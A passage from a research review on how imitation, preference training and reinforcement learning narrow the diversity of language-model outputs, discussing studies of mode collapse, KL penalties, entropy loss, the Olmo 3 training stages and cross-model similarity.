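Whether a learner can cope without its expert also depends on what it learns from the expert. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a ten-by-ten grid for rewards of different sizes. Some learners could watch a trained expert for ten rounds, and then all learners searched alone for ten more. Some watchers copied the expert's movements by heading towards its position, while others raised their estimate of the value of any action they saw it take. Within each group, some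 learners built a map of the grid and used it to plan, while others learned only which actions had led to rewards in each square.

While the expert was present, all the learners that watched it did better than the solo learners. After it left, performance fell sharply among learners that copied movements without keeping a map, to below that of solo learners without a map. Learners that copied movements and kept a map continued to improve and overtook those that had copied values.

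Keßler and colleagues then changed the environment when the expert left. When they moved the starting positions, watchers with maps kept a clear lead over solo learners with maps. When they swapped two of the rewards, almost every kind of learner did worse at first, but all those with maps recovered. Learners that copied an expert could therefore still adapt later, as long as they had also built up knowledge they could use to plan.

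A learner can benefit even from watching others who are not experts. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. It sees what others choose but not what they earn, so it judges their choices partly against its own experience. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the best policy, so learning from others does not limit what the learner can achieve in this setting. In their tests, it also learned faster than it would have alone, even when the relevant agents it watched were not experts.

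These gains can also build up. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, reports that reinforcement-learning agents improved from one generation to the next when their training balanced learning from others with learning on their own.

### Advice in words

People often guide others with words instead of demonstrations. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied this in ten simple video games whose rules players had to discover. The 120 human participants played either without help or with advice that an earlier player, human or computer, had written. A computer player took the same tests.

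The computer player treats advice as evidence about the rules. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and favours those that score highly on

P(what it has seen | rules) × P(the advice | rules) × P(rules).

The middle term is a language model's estimate of the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that advice. If a message says to avoid yellow, rules that make yellow deadly become more plausible, though contrary experience can still outweigh the message.

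Human advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the computer player. Warnings reduced deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games. In a game that required making tools, players who had read about toolmaking discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. This is direct evidence that guidance can speed up discovery as well as prevent mistakes.

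Human advice raised the computer player's score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed with levels completed, while advice from another computer player raised it by 0.088. People often wrote analogies, general strategies or remarks about their feelings, which were harder for the computer player to use.

Colas and colleagues also set up chains of ten computer players, in which each player had only two lives in a game before writing advice for the next. Performance rose over the generations in all eight games that the first player hadn't already mastered, although in two of them later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones.

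About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and some of these restricted exploration. In one game, a person and a computer player who had read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. A single touch could have corrected the mistake, but anyone who believed the warning had a good reason not to touch one. Weighing advice against evidence can't protect learners from bad advice if the advice stops them from collecting that evidence.

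### People who pick the problem

The agents in these studies had a definite reward. Open-ended work often has none, and the most useful thing a person supplies may be the problem itself. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, accepted for publication in July 2026) compared ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. MBA students wrote the human ideas in 2021, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, produced the AI ideas in the table. The score is mean embedding distance, so higher numbers mean more variety.

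| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.773 |
| AI given random personas | 0.757 |
| AI given problems that people had picked | 0.739 |
| AI given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| AI given the plain request | 0.679 |
| AI told to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |

For the human-picked problems, Terwiesch and colleagues showed the model 100 student ideas, asked it for ten different solutions to the problem behind each one, and chose one of the ten at random. This closed about two-thirds of the gap between the plain AI request and people. The "bolder" agent revised each of 100 ideas twice, and many of the revised ideas had the same supposedly novel features, especially scents.

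Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, closed more than four-fifths of the gap. The gain from human-picked problems therefore probably came from having many different starting points, which both people and a list of invented characters can supply. The gain also took 100 student ideas, and one person who gave the model a single problem would presumably get much less variety.

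The human ideas were more varied but not better. In an earlier part of the study, potential customers rated 200 student ideas and 200 from GPT-4, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people tended to want the product, so some of the extra human variety came from ideas that few people would buy.

### Does a demonstration fix the route?

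A demonstration that leads an agent to a reward may also determine how it gets there. Higher final scores, like those of the kickstarted student, don't rule this out, because an agent can score well and still do the task the same way every time.

The DeepMind team tested for this. Every world had two equally good circuits, one the reverse of the other, and the expert showed only one. The agent consistently used the circuit it had seen, even after the expert had gone. So the demonstration let the agent do something it could not otherwise have done, and also determined which of two equally good solutions it used.

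Agents can also settle on one route without a demonstration. In Keßler and colleagues' grid, one reward had two equally good approaches. Most kinds of learner, apparently including solo learners with maps, committed to one approach and stopped updating their estimates for the other. The learners that explored more knew more about the squares around the rewards but settled for poor rewards more often.

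Verbal advice had a similar effect in one of Colas and colleagues' games. Players could survive either by eliminating attackers or by winning back damaged bases, but a message could describe only one of these strategies and so steered later players away from the other. Colas and colleagues suggest that learning from several teachers would help.

How much guidance narrows exploration seems to depend on what it specifies. When Terwiesch and colleagues showed GPT-4 six successful product ideas from earlier classes, its diversity score fell slightly, from 0.585 to 0.572, whereas giving GPT-4o problems to solve raised variety. Unlike a problem, a finished idea suggests what a good answer looks like. The reward also matters. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge could leave its demonstrators' route because it was rewarded for scoring points, not for matching the recording.

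Ideally, researchers would compare the solutions that guided and unguided agents eventually reach. The Go programs come close to this comparison, and the one trained without human games won. But a beginner can learn Go unaided, while in the five-sphere worlds the agents trained without an expert never found a solution to compare.

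## The case that optimisation narrows, whoever supplies the signal

In the last section, some learners settled on one of two equally good routes even though nobody had shown them either. Some researchers think this is typical, that strong training towards any single score concentrates a model on a few answers, and that it matters little whether a person or a program supplies the score.

### What perfect training would produce

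GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a model would look like if training worked perfectly. Under the usual KL penalty, the formula given earlier for the best model implies that, for any two answers,

new odds = base odds × exp(difference in reward / beta).

Suppose a base model uses a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. If both methods earn the same reward, the odds stay at nine to one whatever the value of beta, as explained earlier.

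Now suppose the rare method scores 0.1 higher. With a beta of 0.02, the exponential term is exp(5), or about 148, and the rare method produces 94% of the answers. The two methods are equally likely only when beta is about 0.046. In a toy problem with different numbers, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference should switch at a beta of 0.132, and in training the switch came at a beta between 0.15 and 0.10.

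A developer who wanted an even split would therefore need a different beta for each pair of answers, and one setting can't provide that across thousands of problems.

### Why reversing the penalty doesn't solve this

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers, so an answer that the new model has stopped giving adds nothing to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and grows without limit as the new model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. Researchers therefore often expect forward KL to preserve variety.

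GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this expectation comes from a different situation, in which the new distribution is too simple to match its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL spreads over both. A language model can represent both peaks under either penalty, so what matters is whether the best-scoring distribution has two peaks at all. With forward KL, that distribution is

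new probability = beta × base probability / (L − reward),

where L is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities sum to one. Methods with equal rewards have the same denominator, so a nine-to-one imbalance again stays as it was. If the rare method scores 0.1 higher, the two formulas give it these shares:

| Beta | Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
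| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99.1% |

Forward KL causes less narrowing when beta is small, but one method still dominates. With a beta of 0.001, cutting the common method from 90% to 0.9% raises the reward by about 0.09 and the penalty by only about 0.004.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) nevertheless recommends forward KL, on the grounds that it makes a model keep rehearsing what it could already do. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because forward KL can protect pass@k even though a user who asks once will nearly always get the same method. A method with a 0.9% share under forward KL has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, whereas under reverse KL it would never appear.

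### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). From each batch, it takes the good answer that the reference model finds most likely and uses it as an anchor. Every answer above a quality threshold then receives

anchor's reward + beta × log(anchor's base probability / answer's base probability).

In the nine-to-one example with equal rewards and a beta of 0.02, the rare method gets a bonus of 0.02 × log 9, or about 0.044. This multiplies its odds by nine, exactly cancelling the imbalance. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The technique needs no separate judge of variety, but it can only raise the reward of answers the model produces.

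In the simplest test, a small Qwen model had to give a random number, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, the model gave both about equally often in many runs.

The results on realistic tasks are weaker. On creative requests, the best version of MARA scored 1.60 on a second reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with its group's average. The number of functionally different answers rose from 4.0 to 4.6. But diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, was 0.193 for both, below the base model's 0.220.

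In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method with the same number of evaluations, though only two of the four gains were statistically significant. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules barely changed in three settings and fell from 67 to 59 in the fourth, so the additional high-scoring molecules don't clearly seem to add variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the objective, and proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. A success that occurs 10% of the time then counts nine times as much as one that occurs 90% of the time. In theory, this leads a model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, without needing the KL penalty to prevent collapse.

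### Why real training narrows further

When 1s and 2s earned equal rewards in the number test, the best model would have kept the base model's mix of the two, but in nearly every run the model stopped producing one of them. The formula for perfect training can't explain this, so part of the cause must be the training process itself.

One part is that common answers get larger updates. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse a simplified model that stores a separate score, or logit, for each answer. A basic reinforcement-learning update changes the logit by

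learning rate × answer's probability × advantage,

where the advantage is how much better the answer did than average. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 and the same advantage, the logit of the common one rises nine times as fast. Without a penalty to push back, the gap widens.

Chance can also narrow the range of methods a model uses. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes small experiments with two methods that started equally likely and earned the same reward. Their probabilities still drifted apart during training, generally further when the model learned from smaller groups of answers. A method rarely recovered once it appeared less than once per group on average. In groups of eight, a method used 10% of the time is below that level.

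*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back along with another of the same colour. The colour with the most balls tends to be drawn more often, so early luck has lasting effects.

### A control case without human judges

In RLVR, a program marks the answers, so it can show whether narrowing requires human judgment. Cui and colleagues used it to train 11 open models, from four families, on mathematics and programming. They started from base models, without first fine-tuning them on demonstrations or preferences, and used no KL penalty.

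Policy entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next word-piece, fell almost to zero during training. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added little to either.

In every run, the relation between the two closely followed

performance = b − a × exp(entropy),

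where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. As entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, accuracy rises from 16% to 37%. Using up the remaining 0.5 raises it only to 50%, and then there is no entropy left to lose. The ceiling is b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

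The ceiling applies only if nobody intervenes. Entropy falls when answers that are already likely also score well, and rises when a rare answer succeeds. A small share of word-pieces accounts for much of the fall. When Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on the most influential 0.02% of them, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, and its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 16.2% to 30.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only about two points on average from the same approach. An ordinary KL penalty kept entropy stable but made performance worse.

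Later work also suggests that models don't have to give up entropy to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a bonus for uncertainty whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model kept improving on the 2024 AIME and finished ahead of one trained without the bonus. Across training, entropy was almost uncorrelated with average accuracy on the 2025 AIME (0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it on a programming benchmark (−0.89). Cui and colleagues' curve therefore describes what happens under one kind of training, and they acknowledge that it may not be universal.

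An even stricter control uses random rewards, which can't reflect correctness or human preference. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy still fell across many model families with such rewards. It attributes this to clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change a probability. At least some loss of entropy therefore comes from the algorithm alone.

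However, entropy also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes or words the same solution more consistently, so low entropy doesn't prove that the model has lost good methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore uses the term "collapse" only for a loss of different methods among valid, correct solutions.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. The answers became less varied in wording, logic and meaning throughout training, even with an algorithm designed to encourage exploration. In a smaller sample, answers to 45% of the training problems ended up following at most two patterns of reasoning, compared with 22% for problems the model hadn't trained on. These counts include wrong answers, so variety could have fallen simply because the model replaced wrong answers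 with right ones. But *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that variety also fell on questions the model had not solved, where that explanation doesn't apply.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* counts only correct solutions. Its problems had up to 355 correct solutions each, yet every frontier model tested produced an effective number below 1.5. The narrowing is severe, but developers usually train such models on human preferences too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

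Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that narrowing requires human judges. They don't show that human judges add nothing to it.

### The reply from those who blame guidance

People still choose the problems for RLVR, and Jin and colleagues found that entropy generally fell further when those problems were less varied. If a base model uses one method nine times as often as another because the people who wrote its training text did, rewarding both methods equally leaves that human preference in place.

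People also choose how answers are scored. Most RLVR rewards each answer separately, but *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that optimise pass@k directly, so a model benefits from making varied attempts. The same checker can encourage more or less variety depending on how developers use it.

These points are correct, but they show only that people are responsible for how they set up the optimisation. They don't show that ratings or demonstrations narrow a model more than a program's score would, which is the claim made against guidance.

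The better reply is that human preferences add biases that a checker doesn't have, such as raters' taste for familiar text. Suppose raters score the common method in the nine-to-one example 0.1 higher. With a beta of 0.02, the rare method's share falls from 10% to about 0.07%, whereas perfect training with a checker would have left it at 10%. Optimisation amplifies a difference that the raters introduced.

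Some of that difference may come from how developers summarise preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) points out that people's preferences differ and can have several peaks, and that a reward model with a single score averages these differences away. Disagreement among raters could in principle help preserve variety if the reward reflected it.

Human examples can also counteract a checker's effects. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model trained with only a programmed reward to fix bugs was the most accurate, but its edits no longer resembled those of human programmers. Adding a reward for resembling human demonstrations gave the best balance between accuracy and human-like edits. This result concerns style, so it doesn't show that the model kept more ways of solving each problem.

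### An experiment that could separate the two views

Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same problems, using a checker for some copies, human ratings for others and AI ratings for the rest. Each problem would need several correct methods that a program could tell apart. Researchers should compare copies that have reached the same accuracy and are the same KL distance from the base model. Otherwise, the most heavily trained copies would probably narrow most, whichever signal they were trained on.

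The measure would be the effective number of methods among correct answers. If the copies trained on human ratings kept fewer methods than those trained with the checker, human judgment would be adding to the narrowing. If all three groups lost about the same number, optimisation would be enough to explain the loss. If the copies trained on human ratings and those trained on AI ratings both kept fewer methods than those trained with the checker, the likely cause would be learned preferences in general rather than anything specific to people.

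It would also help to compare which methods survive in separate training runs. If two methods start out equally likely and chance decides between them, some runs should end up with one and some with the other. A bias that raters share should push every run towards the same method, making separately trained models more alike as well as making each one less varied. Karouzos and colleagues' study of the Olmo 3 models allows only a rougher comparison, because those models differ in their training data as well as in the kind of signal they received.

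## Where feedback training loses variety

Researchers argued about whether human feedback makes language models repetitive before they had models whose training stages they could compare. The best-known early example was a model that, it turned out, had been trained differently than people assumed.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) examined text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that there was no single answer, often giving each next word-piece a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, chose fairly evenly among the numbers, slightly favouring 42.

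Editing an answer partway through made little difference. Janus inserted a sentence suggesting that people who believe in bugs are mistaking shadows for substance. The model adapted to this, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the answers became nonsense without becoming usefully varied.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used it on this model, and added a correction. OpenAI had apparently fine-tuned the model on highly rated sample answers. So the model did learn from human feedback, but by imitating approved answers rather than by reinforcement learning.

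RLHF could still have the same effect. Janus repeats Paul Christiano's anecdote about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party no matter what story it was given to continue.

A reply from the research company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's next-word probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the trained models. The reply suggested that the KL penalty had kept the RLHF model close to its starting point, a restraint that ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

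One commenter objected that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a model may word each sentence of a story in many ways and still end every story at a wedding. The commenter had also found it much harder to get different kinds of poetry from text-davinci-003 than from its predecessor. The post's author replied that they had tried using embeddings to compare whole answers, but had given up because similar answers came out far apart.

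The objection seems right, since four prompts about random numbers reveal little about stories or poems. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured the variety of both next-word predictions and whole outputs in a controlled series of models. It found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected these two kinds of variety differently. Both sides may therefore have described their own observations correctly.

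### A test with human summaries and human judges

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) avoided the guesswork by training models themselves. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with seven billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.05. People supplied both the demonstrations and the judgments, which has since become unusual.

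GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each model's summaries with human ones. The RLHF model's summaries won more often than the SFT model's on both Reddit posts and news articles, though neither model had trained on news. Both models did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF improved the summaries on both without making the model less sensitive to the change. The reward model's agreement with human choices fell only slightly, from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news.

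RLHF had a clearer advantage on a second task, following instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested another team's trained models on two kinds of unfamiliar request. On the easier kind, the SFT and RLHF models lost about as much quality as each other relative to reference answers, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On the harder kind, where one request contained several steps that built on each other, the RLHF model lost much less quality than the SFT model.

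To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

Kirk and colleagues also took one summary from each of the 500 posts and compared those with each other. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, but only slightly. They also tested a third method, best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 relies on the same human judgments as RLHF, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the SFT model's in wording and meaning. The judgments alone therefore can't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike,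 and something about the reinforcement learning must have contributed. This comparison can't show whether the same is true of the much larger loss of variety among summaries of the same post, because there they compared only RLHF and SFT.

Increasing the KL penalty should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but it made the summaries less varied. It also made them worse, as expected.

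RLHF made summaries more reliable but less varied. This result may not hold for longer answers. In early tests, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts. Their comparison also starts with the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety the demonstrations had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

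Karouzos and colleagues started one step earlier, with the base model. They could trace where variety disappeared because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They studied 13 versions, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic and programming to stories and contested questions. For most tasks, they used 500 prompts and took 16 answers to each.

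The versions belong to three lines:

- Think writes out its reasoning before answering. It learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then from about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally from reinforcement learning with programmed checks.
- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by GPT models, and the same kind of reinforcement learning as Think.
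- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points. Diversity here is mean embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
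| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, almost all the loss of variety came from imitation, before training introduced any preference judgments. People who blamed RLHF had expected the opposite.

The figure of −38 for Instruct compares its diversity after SFT with the base model's, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT. That model had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and fine-tuning it on a broader set of examples raised this to 62%, a gain of 24 points. Imitation can evidently widen the range of a model's answers as well as narrow it, depending on what the model imitates and where it starts.

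The effect of DPO also depended on the model's earlier training and on the task, so a single number can't summarize it. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code will do, it removed 63 points from Instruct, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it added 21.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of Think's answers and slightly reduced that of Instruct's, although both models were trained with the same method. The largest change was on GSM8K, where the variety of Instruct's answers fell by 37 points. No person judged those answers, so the drop supports the view that optimisation can narrow a model without human judges.

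Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up, since both lines finished at about a third of the base model's level. They think that raising this final level would require changing the training algorithm. That may be right, but the two lines are not independent, because Instruct's starting point came from Think and its preference training drew on the same pool of prompts. A line fine-tuned on broad data from the base model onwards might have finished at a different level of diversity.

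Instruct's recovery can't be credited to its broader sources alone, because its examples also differed from the other dataset's in leaving out the written reasoning and including requests to use software tools. The results don't show whether larger models, or models from other developers, lose variety at the same stages.

### Did RL-Zero keep its variety by learning less?

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning preserves variety when nobody supplies demonstrations or preferences first. Most RL-Zero models hadn't changed much, and a model that still makes most of its old mistakes will still give varied answers. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of the problems right on its first try, the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, and Think got 93%.

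One version is more informative because it did learn a hard task. RL-Zero-Code 3.1, which trained for longer on programming, raised its first-try success on the programming test HumanEval from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Karouzos and colleagues compared its correct programs in two ways:

| Model | Difference in meaning among correct programs | Difference in structure among correct programs |
|---|---|---|
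| Base | 0.168 | 0.590 |
| RL-Zero-Code 3.1 | 0.124 | 0.576 |
| Instruct | 0.142 | 0.593 |
| Think | 0.126 | 0.531 |

RL-Zero-Code 3.1 was about as narrow as Think in meaning, measured with embeddings designed for code, but close to the base model in structure. This is one model on one test, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some of RL-Zero's apparent advantage would disappear if it learned as much as the other lines.

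The loss of diversity also depended somewhat on the kind of reward. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88% when rewarded for passing code tests. Training still improved the instruction-following version, raising its success rate on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 45% to 60%.

### Does the written reasoning cause the loss?

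Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because they reason in a set format before answering. They gave the models an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, but on most tasks the answers were as similar to each other as before. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that users can't restore it by switching the reasoning off.

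Their results for summaries don't fit this conclusion. Without the reasoning, the diversity score on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with the base model's 0.279. But the summaries also got much worse. Think's win rate against human references on Reddit posts fell from 38% to 12.5%, and much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries. The conclusion holds up better for mathematics and contested questions.

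### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones, to separate the harmless loss of wrong answers from a loss of good ones. If diversity falls nearly as much among the correct answers as among all of them, most of the loss is real narrowing, but if it hardly falls among the correct ones, the model has mainly stopped making mistakes.

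They attribute 83% of the loss on IFEval to real narrowing. The share is 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems), and below 10% on HumanEval. This order makes sense because IFEval's instructions about format leave the content open, so there are many good answers to lose, whereas most of the base model's attempts at a programming problem fail.

The exact percentages are less certain than their order. In the published averages for IFEval, Think's diversity falls by 0.153 among all answers and by 0.146 among correct ones, which would make about 95% of the loss real. The same calculation for MBPP gives about 65%. The models are also measured on different sets of problems, because diversity among correct answers can only be measured where a model gives at least two of them. For the base model, this excludes many problems that the trained models can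 solve.

Variety among correct answers is useful even when the user wants only one answer. A common way to improve accuracy is voting, which takes 16 answers and chooses the most frequent. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning turned off and the mathematics version of RL-Zero were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. With reasoning on, Think gained only 0.4 points from voting on GSM8K, but it was already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

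### Better stories, but fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answer, so a loss of variety is harder to justify. By the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 written for each prompt was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But GPT-4.1 mini preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

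| Model | Effective number of stories out of 16 | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |

At least for these models, most of the improvement in the stories and most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning added little to either.

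A judge that reads two stories at a time can't penalise a model for producing much the same story 16 times. A reader who wants one story is clearly better off with the trained model, but a publisher who needs a hundred might not be. The judge was also an AI model, and its preferences may differ from a human reader's.

Think's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's, though their wording was more varied. Their diversity of meaning scored 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the base model, while their diversity of word sequences scored 0.80, compared with 0.23. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would conclude that training had made the stories more varied.

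Answers to contested questions narrowed even more. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think and Instruct each kept 22% of the base model's diversity. Think's answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions came from different points of view or from incoherence, and they don't know which perspectives disappeared.

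### Guidance at second hand

The largest loss in the Olmo 3 study, 62 points, came from training the Think model to imitate answers written by two teacher models. People guided Think indirectly, by choosing the teachers and prompts and by producing writing the teachers had learned from, but the answers also reflected the teachers' own tendencies. Much of the human guidance for Instruct was also indirect, since GPT models wrote many of its examples and judged some of its preference pairs.

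The study shows that heavy guidance of a certain kind narrows a model, but it can't show that *human* guidance does, because the guidance didn't come mainly from human examples. In Rogers' model, information gets worse as copiers increasingly copy other copiers. Variety may decline in a similar way when models learn from models, although the cause would be having few sources rather than the changing world in Rogers' model.

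The number of sources may matter more than whether they are human. The summaries that Kirk and colleagues used came from many Reddit users, who presumably differed in what they noticed and how they wrote. Think's worked solutions came from two models. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value variety to take examples from several models with different training. Examples from many people might do even better, but the two studies can't confirm this, since Kirk and colleagues didn't measure how much variety the base model lost when it was trained on the human summaries.

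Indirect guidance could also add preferences that people don't have. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. They scored the same answers with reward models and language models acting as judges. These scores tracked the average human rating less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about them.

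Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any score will correlate poorly with average ratings that hardly differ. Still, a reward model has to score both of two answers, and it may score one higher even when people on average like both equally. With a small beta, training can then make the system give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even if the difference in scores is slight. In that case the reward model would cause the loss of variety, and asking the raters directly would have avoided it.

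### Why different developers' models sound alike

The comparisons so far have been between answers from one model, but *Artificial Hivemind* also examines whether models from different developers give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 of them. They tested more than 70 models on these 100 requests and reported results for 25 models in detail.

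The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

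These numbers are less striking when compared with the stricter baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues, which is 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas in response to the same prompt. Two models that average 0.71 therefore give answers no more alike than two different ideas would be, while two that average 0.82 probably do share ideas. Overall, answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

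Schaeffer and colleagues also supplied a missing comparison for the finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. The 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, and from only one if each model resembled only itself. Eight is closer to one, so although the models overlap, an answer's similarity to others still depends a good deal on which model wrote it.

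Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data, text written by other models, memorisation and the alignment process as possible causes of the overlap, but they don't claim to know the cause.

Shared human writing could explain some of this similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that learned from human text would probably do the same without any feedback.

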